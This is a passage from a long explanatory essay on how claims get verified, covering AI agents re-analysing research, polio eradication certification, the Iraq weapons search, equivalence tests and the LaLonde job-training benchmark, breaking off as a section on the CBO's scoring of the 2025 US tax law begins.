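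The same problem could affect Project APE. Claude writes its papers, and Gao and Xiao's checkers were also Claude models. If such checkers re-analysed an APE paper, they might reach the same result partly because they tend to make the same choices as the model that wrote it. Using models from several companies should help, but those models were trained on much of the same published research.

### What all the specifications share

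Zong and Zhang (2026), in *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer*, propose labelling every check with the statement it supports. For example, running a study's own code supports only the statement "the supplied artifact produces these outputs". A claim that the finding holds more widely needs independently generated evidence, which the agents in these projects did not collect.

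Suppose agents re-analysed the bus report with 192 combinations of comparison cities, time periods and employment measures. If a large hospital opened in the subsidised city in the same year, nearly all 192 estimates could include its jobs in the subsidy's effect. The result would look robust because the specifications share the same mistake about what would have happened without the subsidy.

Any fault in the data that no specification removes also affects all of them. As with the canvassing study, the figures could be invented and agents could still reproduce the estimate perfectly. Kubota and colleagues restrict their own system to public datasets, which are harder to invent but can still contain errors like those in the Uzbek figures in the climate study.

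### Whether checking can keep up

Cunningham argues that producing research and checking it used to be largely the same act. A researcher who spent months cleaning data and writing code came to understand the analysis and noticed many of its mistakes. Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape* summarises his economic model of research when machine time can replace nearly all human time. In the model, researchers who want to save effort put in almost none, so they never learn enough to judge the result.

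Journals are already receiving more submissions. Achim reports that submissions to the publisher Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to Springer Nature by over 30 percent. Not all of this is due to AI, since submissions were growing before. Cunningham, in *Claude Code 27*, counts about 3,800 places for articles in 87 economics journals. If 38,000 papers competed for them, one in ten would be accepted. If AI raised the number of papers fivefold, that would fall to one in fifty, and the same referees would have five times as much to read.

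The increase may have much further to go. In a survey of 1,260 social scientists by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, 81 percent had used AI in their research but only 20 percent regularly used coding agents. Regular users of these agents posted more working papers, though this may be because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner.

In Achim's model of peer review, the problem arises partly because editors find it harder to tell strong projects from weak ones. An ambitious project used to be a fairly good sign of quality, because weaker researchers would have found it hard to imitate. Once AI makes imitation easy, referees spend more of their time on weak papers, so they find reviewing less worthwhile and volunteer to do less of it. This is a theoretical result, and nobody has yet measured whether the total amount of verified knowledge is falling.

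Achim cites a survey in which 46 percent of scientists who save time with AI spend over a quarter of that time on checking. This is weaker evidence of a shortage than it may seem, because someone who saves eight hours and spends three of them checking is still five hours ahead. The survey also covers only the time people spend checking AI output they asked for themselves, not the time referees and readers will need later.

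The case against a shortage is that the same tools make checking easier. Human teams in the Brodeur project needed an average of 13 active days per article, so 324 papers would have taken about 4,200 days, or roughly 19 years of work for one person. Kubota and colleagues argue that social science suits automated checking because many studies use the same public surveys, standard statistical models and similar tables. In Achim's model, if reviewers need less time to establish that a paper is sound, verified knowledge increases and reviewers volunteer more of their time.

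Agents already seem useful for the tedious parts of re-analysis. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reruns authors' own code. The system must handle scripts that work only in an unstated order or that look for a file on the author's own computer. A person can usually tell whether the agent has fixed such a problem, because the script then runs and produces the table. Project APE's papers come with code and use public data, so their numbers should be easier to reproduce than those in most papers written by people.

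But 13 days of human work and a few hours of agent time don't produce the same check. The human teams usually had the authors' files and read the code for errors. Kubota and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams led by AI were substantially worse at finding coding and data errors than teams with more human involvement.

Agents are most helpful when they find a specific error, such as a spreadsheet formula that leaves out Belgium, because a person can confirm it within a minute. If an agent reports no errors, the person has to trust it or repeat the search.

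## Certifying that polio is gone

A search that finds nothing is hard to judge in public health too. In 1988 the World Health Organization (WHO) committed to eradicating polio, a virus that can paralyse children, and independent experts will eventually have to decide whether it is gone. No single discovery could prove that it is, although one infected child would be enough to disprove it.

### Presence and absence

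"There is wild poliovirus in Karachi" is an existence claim, and one sewage sample can confirm it. "Wild" virus is the natural kind, not a strain descended from the weakened virus in the oral vaccine. A second laboratory may have to repeat the test in case the first made a mistake, but that is still little work.

"There is no wild poliovirus in Karachi" is a universal claim, because it means that every person in the city is free of the virus. The philosopher Karl Popper pointed out in the 1930s that one white raven refutes "all ravens are black", but no number of black ones can prove it, because a white one might live somewhere nobody has looked. The reverse is true of a pure existence claim such as "there is a white raven", which one example can prove but no number of failed searches can refute.

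The claim about Karachi is easier to verify than the one about ravens because it covers a limited number of people at a particular time. Testing all of them on the same day would more or less settle it. Nobody can do this for a city, let alone the world, so, as with coNP questions, there is a short certificate only if the claim is false. Officials have to rely on searches that found nothing to infer that polio is gone.

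### Why years can pass without a case

Smallpox was easier to certify. WHO's *Report of the 1st Meeting of the Global Commission for the Certification* (1995) explains that the smallpox virus passed only between people and had no silent carriers, so officials could assume that once the disease had disappeared, the virus had too. They announced its eradication in October 1979, exactly two years after the last known case.

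Only about one wild polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, and people without symptoms can still spread the virus. If 600 children catch it, the chance that none of them becomes paralysed is 0.995^600, or about 5 percent. A region with no cases of paralysis could therefore have had several hundred infections.

Suppose the virus infects two people a week in some region. The chance of a year without paralysis is 59 percent, and of three such years, 21 percent. But a virus that infects so few people will often die out by chance within three years. Eichner and Dietz allowed for this in *Eradication of Poliomyelitis* (1996) by simulating a population of 200,000. In such a simulation, a computer runs an epidemic many times, choosing at random who infects whom and who becomes paralysed. The researcher then takes the runs with, say, two years free of paralysis and counts how many still contain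 infections.

After two years without a case, the chance of silent infections could still be as high as 38 percent. It took more than three years without a case to be 95 percent certain that the virus had gone, and even after five years a chance of 0.1 to 1 percent remained. Vaccination reduces infections and so lengthens the gaps between cases, which makes the case count less informative as the campaign approaches success.

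Certifiers now wait at least three years after the last detected wild virus. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) traces the original criteria to Eichner and Dietz's result. The rule seems to be older than Eichner and Dietz's paper, though. A commission for the Americas used a three-year period when it certified that region in 1994, and the global commission adopted the same wait at its first meeting in February 1995. The commissioners may have known of the simulations before publication, but the practice didn't begin with the simulations.

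### What 300 clean tests can rule out

A simple formula gives the most that a clean search can establish. Suppose a laboratory tests n randomly chosen children and finds no virus. If a share p of all children carry it, the chance of n clean tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean tests let the laboratory say, with 95 percent confidence, that no more than 1 percent of children carry the virus. In a region with a million children, that still allows 10,000 carriers. Lowering the limit to one child in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean tests, and no sample short of the whole population lowers it to zero.

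The formula assumes that every test on an infected child detects the virus. If a test detects it only with probability s, the limit rises to 3/(s × n). Waiting for paralysed children is like using a test with an s of 1/200, and s is lower in practice because some of those children never reach the laboratory's records. In Nightingale and colleagues' model of Nigeria, the central estimates are that 0.5 percent of infections cause paralysis, health workers report 90 percent of these cases, and the laboratory detects the virus in 97 percent of adequate samples. If workers also obtain adequate samples from 95 percent of the reported cases, the chance of detecting any one infection is about 0.41 percent. A clean record is then compatible with about 720 infections instead of 600.

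The formula also assumes the tests are independent. If the virus infects whole villages at a time, testing ten children in each of 30 villages is hardly better than testing one in each. The 300 tests then count as about 30, and the limit rises from 1 percent to about 10 percent. If testers can't reach a tenth of the villages, even a million negative tests from the others give no direct evidence about the children in the unreached villages.

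### What certifiers examine

Because nobody can observe absence directly, certifiers mostly examine the quality of the search. Polio is one of several causes of acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden weakness of the limbs, so even a country without polio should find at least one case of such paralysis a year for every 100,000 children under 15 if it is looking properly. A country with 10 million children should report at least 100 cases a year. If it reports 20, it is probably missing many, and might miss polio as well.

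WHO's 1995 criteria also ask for:

- at least 80 percent of the expected routine reports, including reports that say "zero cases";
- an investigation within 48 hours for at least 80 percent of cases;
- two stool samples within 14 days of the start of the illness from at least 80 percent of cases;
- samples from healthy children living nearby, ideally five for each case;
- laboratories that pass regular proficiency tests.

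Many countries now also test sewage, which can contain virus from people who never fall ill. At least half of the samples should contain enteroviruses, the group of gut viruses that includes polio. If most contain none, the collectors may have chosen a bad site or let the samples spoil.

Independent committees review each country's records, and regional commissions visit countries to verify them. The commissions certify only whole regions. The commission for the Americas had records of 6,000 investigated cases of paralysis and 25,000 clean stool samples since the last case of wild polio. If those samples were independent, then by the formula above at most about one in 8,000 samples of that kind would contain the virus. In 1995 the global commission warned that there must be no "blind" spots, such as countries at war.

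### The cases in Borno

Nigeria shows why blind spots matter. In 2015 WHO took the country off the list of those where wild polio was endemic, or continuously present. The last known case had occurred in July 2014. *A spatial model of Wild Poliovirus Type 1 in Kano State, Nigeria* estimated in October 2015 that there was a 91 percent chance that the virus had gone from Kano, and treated this as an upper limit on the chance for Africa as a whole. Another model, described in *Characterization of environmental and clinical surveillance inputs to support prospective integrated modeling*, gave a 93 percent chance for Nigeria by the end of 2015, even if surveillance caught only half of the cases.

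Then four children in the north-eastern state of Borno developed paralysis, two in July 2016 and two in August. Nnadi, Damisa and colleagues (2017), in *Continued Endemic Wild Poliovirus Transmission in Security-Compromised Areas*, report that the closest known relative of the polioviruses that infected them came from Borno in 2013, so the virus had been spreading undetected for about three years. An armed insurgency had kept polio workers out of roughly half the state's settlements and destroyed nearly two thirds of its health facilities.

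Doctors found all four cases in areas that polio workers could reach, but two of the children came from families who had left areas the workers couldn't reach. Doctors found the virus because people had carried it to places where workers were looking for it. Reviewers also found patchy reporting in some fully accessible places, so the war doesn't explain all the gaps in surveillance.

Certifiers looking at the usual indicators would have seen little wrong, because most Nigerian districts were reporting at least ten times the target rate of paralysis cases. But a district can exceed the target by finding many cases in its accessible towns, even if nobody counts the children in villages beyond the front line.

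Nightingale and colleagues later estimated that surveillance had only a 5 to 9 percent chance each month of detecting the virus if it infected one child in 100,000 in a single district. At 7 percent a month, the chance of missing it for 23 months is 0.93^23, or about 19 percent. If the odds were even to start with, the odds rule raises them to about 5.3 to 1 that the virus was gone, a probability of 84 percent. Their full calculation gives 85 percent.

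The virus was still there, but that doesn't refute the estimate, since things with a 15 percent chance happen fairly often. The assumption of even starting odds matters more. If officials had started with only a 20 percent chance that the virus was gone, the same 23 months would have raised it to just 57 percent. Nightingale and colleagues admit that even odds could be optimistic right after a case. They also assume that paralysis reporting and sewage testing miss the virus independently, though a war can disrupt both.

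Nigeria's surveillance hasn't detected wild polio since 2016. By August 2020, when officials certified that transmission there had stopped, the model's estimate had risen to 98 percent. Nigeria had by then gone four years without a detection and was sampling sewage at many more sites.

### Where certification stands in 2026

Five of WHO's six regions are certified free of wild polio, and two of the three wild types are officially extinct (Global Polio Eradication Initiative, *GCC reviews global certification criteria*, 2022). Type 1 remains endemic in Afghanistan and Pakistan, which together had 52 cases in 2025 (Herriman, *Polio cases rise in Afghanistan*, 2026). By late October 2026, Afghanistan had 42 cases for the year, twice its 2025 total (Xinhua, *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases*, 2026). Pakistan had seven (UA.News, *Pakistan records seven wild poliovirus cases since start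 of 2026*, 2026).

Pakistan's sewage results make its low case count less reassuring. In August, it had only three cases but already had 118 positive sewage samples, according to Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Records 4 New Polio Cases as 2026 Total Rises to 19* (2026). When the global commission met in November 2025, Karachi had reported no cases that year, but related viruses kept turning up in its sewage, so the virus was still spreading there.

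A count can also stay low because nobody has tested the samples. From October 2025, a border closure stopped Afghanistan from sending samples to the laboratory in Islamabad. The *Summary Report from the Twenty-seventh Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2026) lists nine Afghan cases as of late October 2025. The total for that year later reached 21, and some of the increase may have come from testing the backlog.

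The target dates for certifying eradication have repeatedly slipped. In 1995 officials hoped to certify the world by 2003. In late 2024 the programme aimed to stop wild polio by the end of 2025 and certify its eradication by the end of 2027. The Global Commission for Certification of Poliomyelitis Eradication considered this unlikely in its *Summary Report from the Twenty-sixth Meeting of the Global Commission for Certification* (2025). A year later the commission called stopping transmission even by the end of 2026 "highly unlikely" and ruled out certification before 2029. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) still gave 2026 as the target in May, but there have been dozens of cases since then, and the commission's pessimism looks justified.

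A certificate would also be limited to wild virus. In populations with too little vaccination, the weakened virus in the oral vaccine can spread, change and regain its ability to paralyse. Type 2 viruses of this kind had caused 161 cases in 2025 by mid-November, about three times as many as wild polio caused in the whole year. Someone who hears that the world is free of wild polio could easily conclude that polio no longer paralyses anyone.

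### The search for weapons in Iraq

An American-led coalition invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because its leaders said the country had banned weapons. One warehouse of new nerve gas shells would have confirmed an important part of this claim. The coalition created the Iraq Survey Group, a team of more than 1,000 people, to look for such weapons, and it searched for over a year. According to press reports in late 2003, the group had already spent about $300 million, and the US government was asking for another $600 million.

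The group reported in 2004 that it had found no stockpiles, only a small number of old chemical munitions. It judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had not resumed production. Besides searching sites, investigators questioned the people who had run the weapons programmes and studied captured documents, which helped explain what had happened to the weapons. That is better evidence than an unsuccessful search alone, although the witnesses had reasons to lie and weapons, unlike a virus, can be hidden deliberately.

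How much the search established depends on the size of what it might have missed. Suppose it had a 90 percent chance of finding a large stockpile but only a 10 percent chance of finding any particular buried shell. Finding nothing would then reduce the odds that a stockpile existed by 90 percent, but the odds that the shell existed by only 10 percent.

*The New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had found about 5,000 old chemical munitions in Iraq between 2004 and 2011, all made before 1991. The claim that Iraq had no chemical weapons was therefore literally false. The evidence still best supports the narrower claim that Iraq had no active programme and no usable modern stockpile, which was more relevant to deciding whether to go to war.

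### Showing that a policy has no effect

"The bus subsidy had no effect on employment" is also a claim of absence. Researchers often make such claims because their estimate isn't statistically significant. But suppose a second study of the subsidy estimates a gain of 0.5 percent, with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. That estimate isn't significantly different from either zero or the original consultant's 2 percent. A small or noisy study can nearly always get a non-significant result, just as a country that tests few children can report that it has no polio.

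An equivalence test checks whether a study can rule out every effect large enough to matter. The council first decides what counts as large enough. Suppose it chooses 1 percent in either direction, or about 2,000 people in work. The researchers then test whether the effect is below +1 percent and, separately, whether it is above −1 percent. If both tests succeed at the 5 percent level, they can conclude that any effect is too small for the council to care about. This is the same as checking that the 90 percent confidence interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.645 standard errors) lies entirely between −1 and +1 percent.

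| Estimated effect | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be smaller than 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.8 | −0.8 to 1.8 | No | No |
| 0.1% | 0.4 | −0.6 to 0.8 | No | Yes |
| 0.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 2.0% | 0.4 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes | No |

The study's estimate of 0.5 percent, with a standard error of 0.8, leaves open whether the subsidy raised employment and whether any increase was large enough to matter. With a standard error of 0.2, the same estimate would mean that the subsidy probably raised employment, but by too little to matter.

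Passing an equivalence test takes a lot of data. With a standard error of 0.8, a study can't pass even if its estimate is exactly zero, because the interval runs from −1.3 to 1.3. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many independent observations.

Researchers can also cheat by choosing a loose threshold. If the council allowed effects of up to 2 percent, the study with the standard error of 0.8 would pass. The polio model has a similar threshold, treating the virus as gone once infections fall below one child in 100,000 in every district. When Nightingale and colleagues tried a looser threshold of one in 10,000, the model already gave a high probability by mid-2015 that Nigeria was free of polio, a year before the cases in Borno. A council should set its threshold before anyone sees the results and base it on what would change its decision.

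Even a convincing citywide result can hide an effect in one district. If employment rose by 5 percent in a district with a tenth of the city's workers and did not change elsewhere, citywide employment would rise by only 0.5 percent. A council that introduced the subsidy to help that district would have to measure employment there separately.

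## A job training programme and the assumption no data can test

A precise estimate of a policy's effect can still be wrong if it relies on a bad comparison. Economists can measure this error unusually well for a US job training programme from the 1970s, because it chose its trainees by lottery. The lottery gave a trustworthy estimate of the programme's effect, and researchers have spent four decades checking whether they could have found it without the lottery.

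The National Supported Work programme took people with very poor job prospects: women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. Applicants selected for the programme got a guaranteed job for 9 to 18 months, working in a small crew with a counsellor, and then had to find ordinary work. The rest got nothing from the programme. Selection was random, so the later earnings of those not selected show roughly what the participants would have earned without training.

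*Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (LaLonde, 1986) compared the experiment's estimate with the estimates a researcher might have reported without a lottery. LaLonde kept the trainees but replaced the lottery's losers with people from two national surveys. The surveys were the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID), which follows the same households for years, and the Current Population Survey (CPS), linked to social security records. He then used the standard methods of the time to adjust for the differences between the groups.

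### Fifteen thousand dollars in the wrong direction

Most later work uses a subset of LaLonde's men, 185 trainees and 260 lottery losers, whose earnings in 1974 are known. Dehejia and Wahba (1999) report in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies* that these trainees earned $1,794 more in 1978 than the lottery losers, but $15,205 less than the men in the PSID and $8,498 less than the men in the CPS.

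These raw gaps don't measure the effect of training, because the two groups were already very different. The average man in the PSID was 35 and had earned about $19,000 in 1975, while the average trainee in the subset was 26 and had earned about $1,500. Researchers adjust for such differences, and LaLonde wanted to know whether the adjustment works.

For his full sample of men it didn't. In the experiment, the estimated effect of training was +$886 a year. When LaLonde adjusted for everything he had measured, including age, schooling, race, marriage and earlier earnings, he got −$1,228 with the PSID and −$805 with the CPS. An official who relied on either figure would have concluded that the training did harm.

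### The missing half of the table

Each person has two "potential outcomes": what they would earn with training, Y(1), and without it, Y(0). The effect of training on that person is Y(1) − Y(0), but nobody can observe both outcomes. Suppose four people have the same age, schooling and past earnings.

| | Trained? | Earnings with training, Y(1) | Earnings without training, Y(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
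| Dee | Yes | $7,000 | ? |
| Eli | Yes | $5,000 | ? |
| Fay | No | ? | $5,000 |
| Gus | No | ? | $3,000 |

The average effect on the people who trained is

average Y(1) among the trained − average Y(0) among the trained

The first average is $6,000. The second is missing, so a researcher fills it in with the $4,000 that Fay and Gus earned on average, and concludes that training added $2,000. This is right only if Dee and Eli would also have averaged $4,000 without training. If they were more determined than Fay and Gus, they might have averaged $6,000 anyway, in which case the training added nothing. Both possibilities fit every number in the table. Adding a million more people wouldn't show which is true, because each new row would have a question mark too.

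The researcher assumes that, among people with the same measured characteristics, those who trained and those who didn't would have earned the same on average without training. Economists call this "unconfoundedness", and it means that no remaining unmeasured difference between the two groups matters for earnings. It is a claim about the question marks in the last column, so no data can confirm it.

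A lottery makes the assumption believable because chance decided who trained. Some doubt remains because many people never gave a follow-up interview. At 27 months, the response rate was 72 percent among trainees and 68 percent among lottery losers. LaLonde thinks any resulting bias is probably small. The $1,794 benchmark is also imprecise. Its standard error is $633, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about $550 to $3,030.

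### A comparison that passed its tests

Researchers can test the assumption indirectly. If two groups are comparable, they should have had similar earnings before the training, after adjustment for characteristics such as age. LaLonde applied this test to his comparisons and found that it could mislead in both directions.

One of his comparison groups was 118 women from the PSID who had received welfare in 1975 and weren't working when surveyed in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within about $100 of the trainees', and different methods of analysis all gave similar estimates, showing that training raised women's earnings by about $3,000 a year. A careful researcher would have trusted that result, but the experiment's estimate was $851.

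The comparison went wrong because the lottery losers' average earnings rose from $877 in 1975 to $3,819 in 1979 without any training, while those of the 118 women rose only from $937 to $1,602. Perhaps women who apply to a work programme are more ready than others to take a job, a difference that wouldn't show up in their past earnings.

Another comparison gave an estimate of $870, almost exactly the experimental result. But the two groups' adjusted earnings had differed by about $1,500 before the training, so a careful researcher would have rejected it.

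### Matching trainees with similar men

Dehejia and Wahba argued that LaLonde's methods failed partly because most of the men in the surveys were very different from the trainees. They used a "propensity score", which is the estimated probability that a man with given characteristics belongs to the trainee group rather than the survey. Men with the same true score have, on average, the same measured characteristics, so a researcher can match on this one number instead of matching on age, schooling, earnings and every other measured characteristic at once.

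They discarded the 12,611 of the 15,992 CPS men whose scores were lower than every trainee's. Then they matched each trainee to the remaining man with the closest score, using some men more than once. In the PSID, only 56 men served as matches for the 185 trainees.

| Method | PSID | CPS |
|---|---|---|
| Raw difference | −$15,205 | −$8,498 |
| Regression on the full survey | $731 | $972 |
| Matching on the propensity score | $1,691 | $1,582 |
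| Experiment | $1,794 | $1,794 |

The matched estimates are very close to the experimental result, but the one from the PSID has a standard error of about $2,200, so its accuracy must be partly luck. The results also depended on knowing each man's earnings in 1974. Without them, one of the PSID estimates fell to −$1,023. Dehejia and Wahba could test how much that variable mattered because they had data on it, but nobody can run the same test on a variable that no survey recorded.

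Smith and Todd, in *Does Matching Overcome Lalonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?*, re-analysed the data and found that the estimates depended heavily on which variables went into the score and which men were in the sample. Dehejia (2005), in *Practical propensity score matching*, replied that they had applied formulas developed for one sample to others, where they left the groups unbalanced on characteristics such as race and education. When he developed a new formula for each sample, his estimates matched the experimental result every time. But he also tried each formula on the other samples to see how fragile the results were.

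| Sample of men | Experiment | Matching, formula chosen for the sample | Matching, formulas from other samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaLonde's | $886 | $863 to $880 | −$1,419 to $247 |
| Dehejia and Wahba's | $1,794 | $1,589 to $1,869 | $1,283 to $1,991 |
| Smith and Todd's | $2,717 | $2,705 to $2,711 | −$77 to $1,494 |

In the first and third rows, the chosen formulas come within $25 of the experiment's result, but their standard errors range from about $800 to $1,500, so nobody should expect that accuracy again. Dehejia says that a careful researcher without the experiment would have rejected the estimates for these two samples as too fragile and kept only those for his and Wahba's sample. He regards this as a success, because the fragility showed where the method was unreliable. He calls a "judgment-free method" for such problems the Holy Grail of the field, and doesn't expect anyone to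 find it.

### Ten methods that agree

Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, review the work that followed LaLonde's paper. They also took Dehejia and Wahba's sample, removed trainees and survey men who had no close counterpart in the other group, and applied ten methods to the rest, from simple regression to machine learning.

The ten methods then largely agreed. With the CPS, all their estimates were near the experimental benchmark, which was $1,911 for the trainees who remained. With the PSID, all their estimates were negative, while the experimental benchmark was +$306. The estimates were too imprecise to rule out chance as the reason for this difference. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most of the estimates were again negative.

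Because all ten methods assume unconfoundedness, their agreement showed only that they had measured the same difference between trainees and similar men in the survey, not that the training had caused it. An AI agent's many specifications can likewise share one mistake.

Imbens and Xu then ran a placebo test, which estimates an effect that must be zero. They estimated the effect of the training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The estimate was close to zero with the lottery losers as the comparison group, but with either survey, every method gave a large negative effect, even after the trimming.

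This is a warning, but it doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong. The main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings, which the placebo test can't do because those earnings are its outcome. If a bad year in 1975 was the only important difference between the groups, the main analysis could be right even though the placebo test fails. With the CPS data, the main estimate was about right. Imbens and Xu think this success, which they call an outlier, may have given researchers "a false sense of confidence".

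A method can also get the average right and still be wrong about particular people. With the full CPS, one method came close to the experimental average, but its estimates for different kinds of trainee ran from −$5,667 to $7,102. The same method applied to the experiment gave estimates from −$236 to $3,817. An official who used the survey estimates to decide whom to train could have turned away people who would have benefited.

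Placebo tests are more reassuring when researchers have more years of data from before the treatment. Imbens and Xu also re-analysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players, which recorded their earnings for six years before they won. The size of a prize had no apparent effect on earlier earnings, and there was good reason to expect none, since chance had played a large part in how much each player won.

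### Trends before a policy and after it

Economists call the assumption behind the consultant's bus report "parallel trends". Unlike unconfoundedness, it allows the cities to start with different levels of employment, as long as employment growth would have been equal without the subsidy.

Differences in earlier growth are easy to see in the training data. The men who joined had earned an average of $2,860 two years before training but $1,472 the year before. People often apply for training after a bad year, and some of them would have recovered anyway. A study that compared their earnings growth with other men's could count this recovery as an effect of the training.

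A test may miss a smaller difference. Suppose the bus subsidy had no effect, but employment in the city was already growing by 1 percentage point a year more than elsewhere and continued to do so. Two years later, the consultant would credit the subsidy with about 2 points. A test for a difference in growth in one earlier year, with a standard error of 0.8 points, would detect the 1-point difference only about a quarter of the time.

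The economist Jonathan Roth has shown that tests of this kind often miss trends large enough to matter, and that studies that pass can be more biased than average. Suppose a chance fluctuation makes the city's employment look low in the last year before the subsidy. Growth up to that year then looks smaller, which helps the study pass, and growth after it looks larger, which exaggerates the effect.

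Even a perfect test of earlier years couldn't prove the assumption, because it is about how the city would have grown in later years without the subsidy. Ashesh Rambachan and Roth therefore suggest asking how badly the assumption could fail before the conclusion changes. They judge the size of that failure against the largest difference in trends seen before the policy.

Suppose the city's growth never differed from the other cities' by more than 0.4 points in any earlier year. If the difference after the subsidy could be M times as large, it could add up to 0.8 × M points over two years. Leaving sampling error aside, the effect of the subsidy is then

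2 ± 0.8 × M percentage points

With M = 1, the effect is between 1.2 and 2.8 points. The range includes zero once M reaches 2.5, so anyone who doubts that the subsidy raised employment has to argue that the trends diverged at least two and a half times as much as they ever had before. That could easily be true if a large hospital opened in the same year. The calculation can't establish whether the trends diverged that much, so the council needs the judgment of someone who knows the city.

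### An invitation that does more than invite

Researchers can sometimes use an "instrument", something that changes who gets trained but has no other connection to earnings. This lets them avoid comparing people who chose training with people who didn't. The requirement that the instrument affect earnings only through training is called the "exclusion restriction".

LaLonde tested a method that first models who joins the programme, often using variables assumed to affect joining but not earnings. His estimates of the effect on women's earnings ranged from $439 to $1,747, depending on the survey and on which variables he left out of the earnings equation. One of the better estimates was $1,129, but to defend it a researcher would have to argue that neither living in a large city nor having been on welfare affects what a woman earns.

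A lottery can provide a much better instrument. Suppose the city sends randomly chosen jobseekers a letter inviting them to train. Of those invited, 40 percent train, and no one trains without an invitation. If the letter raises employment among the invited from 50 to 54 percent, the 4 extra percentage points come from the 40 percent who trained, so training raised their employment by 4/0.40 = 10 points.

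The lottery guarantees that the invited and uninvited people were similar beforehand, but not that the letter affected people only through the training. The letter may also have reminded them to look for work. If the reminder alone accounts for 2 of the 4 points, the effect of training is 2/0.40 = 5 points. Ignoring the reminder's 2 points would therefore overstate the effect of training by 5 points.

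Data can sometimes refute an exclusion restriction. Suppose 55 percent of the invited people skip the training and find work anyway, while 50 percent of the uninvited people neither train nor find work. If the letter has no effect of its own, the first figure means that at least 55 percent of jobseekers would find work without training, and the second means that at least 50 percent would not. These add up to 105 percent, so the letter must have had an effect of its own, unless the figures are due to sampling error.

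If the first figure were 45 percent, the total would be 95 percent and there would be no contradiction. The reminder could still have helped many people, but this test wouldn't detect it. Researchers can look for other signs, for instance by sending the letter to people who aren't eligible to train and checking whether it affects them. Passing such a test makes the restriction more believable but doesn't confirm it.

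### Putting limits on the doubt

The economist Charles Manski proposed starting with what can be concluded from the data without any assumption about the missing outcomes. Suppose 500 of 1,000 jobseekers chose to train, and 300 of those 500 found work. Of the 500 who didn't train, 150 found work. The employment rates are 60 and 30 percent, a gap of 30 percentage points.

Now imagine that all 1,000 had trained. The 300 successes are known, and the other 500 people could all have found work or all have failed to, so between 300 and 800 would have jobs. If nobody had trained, between 150 and 650 would have jobs, by the same reasoning. The effect of training everyone is therefore somewhere between

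- (300 − 650) / 1,000 = −35 percentage points, and
- (800 − 150) / 1,000 = +65 percentage points.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. Studying more people won't narrow it, because half the information about each person is still missing. For earnings, the method doesn't give a finite range unless someone sets a maximum.

Assumptions narrow the range, and the reader can see how much each one narrows it. If training never puts anyone out of work, the effect is between 0 and 65 points. If the people who chose to train also had prospects at least as good as the others', with or without training, the effect is at most the observed gap, and the range shrinks to 0–30 points. The second assumption, though it sounds as harmless as the first, would have been badly wrong for LaLonde's men, whose prospects were much worse than those of the men in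 the surveys.

Another approach asks how strong an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the whole result. In the example, people who trained were twice as likely to find work, a risk ratio (RR) of 2. Suppose determination explains this. Let a be how many times as common determination is among the people who trained, and b how many times as likely determined people are to find work. Determination can then produce a risk ratio of at most

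a × b / (a + b − 1)

Setting a and b equal and solving for the value that produces the observed ratio gives the "E-value", which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2, or about 3.41. Determination could explain the whole gap if it were about 3.41 times as common among the trained and made people about 3.41 times as likely to find work. One number can be smaller only if the other is larger, as with 2.25 and 10, and neither can be below 2.

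Somebody still has to decide whether such a difference is plausible. A factor of 3.41 would be surprising in many studies, but 80 percent of LaLonde's male trainees were Black, compared with 7 percent of the CPS men, a ratio of more than 11. When measured characteristics differ that much, unmeasured ones may differ a lot too. The E-value depends only on the risk ratio, so a careless study gets the same E-value as a careful one that reports the same ratio. It covers only unmeasured differences between the groups, not faulty data or selective reporting.

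### What it costs to draw lots

LaLonde thought the only way to know whether a method had worked was to compare its estimate with an experiment's. Without the lottery, the $3,000 estimate for women would have looked sound, and researchers arguing over matching would have had no experimental result to check their estimates against.

But this check is expensive. LaLonde puts the programme's cost at $9,100 for each woman on welfare and about $6,800 for each of the other trainees, in 1982 dollars and after subtracting the value of what they produced. For the 800 women and 2,083 men who trained in the full experiment, the total was about $21 million, excluding the interviews. Some of this paid for a service the government might have wanted anyway. Still, it is far more than a desk study costs, and few people could afford to repeat the experiment. Someone who doubts a study of a different programme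 may have to pay for a new trial.

Even then the answer can be unclear. The $886 gain for LaLonde's men has a standard error of $476, so it isn't statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

The bus subsidy would be even harder to test. The city could give free passes to randomly chosen residents and see whether they are more likely to find work than residents without passes. But a pass might help someone mainly by giving them an advantage over other jobseekers, which would disappear if everyone had a pass. To learn what a subsidy does to a whole city, researchers would have to assign it at random among many cities and wait years for the results. Some questions can't be tested by random assignment at all. No one can randomly choose which countries will run up debts above 90 percent of GDP, or which parts of the world will warm.

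## The official cost of the 2025 US tax and spending law

Congress relies on an official estimate of a tax bill's cost because it can't test the bill in a randomized trial before voting on it. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), a nonpartisan agency that works for Congress, estimates how a bill would change spending, and the staff of the Joint Committee on Taxation (JCT) estimate how it would change tax revenue. The combined estimate is called the bill's "score".

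In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that extended his 2017 tax cuts, added new ones, and cut spending on health care and food aid. CBO (2025) estimated that it would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits from 2025 to 2034. In a second estimate that differed only in what it compared the law with, CBO estimated that the law would reduce deficits by $366 billion over the same years.

### How a bill gets its score

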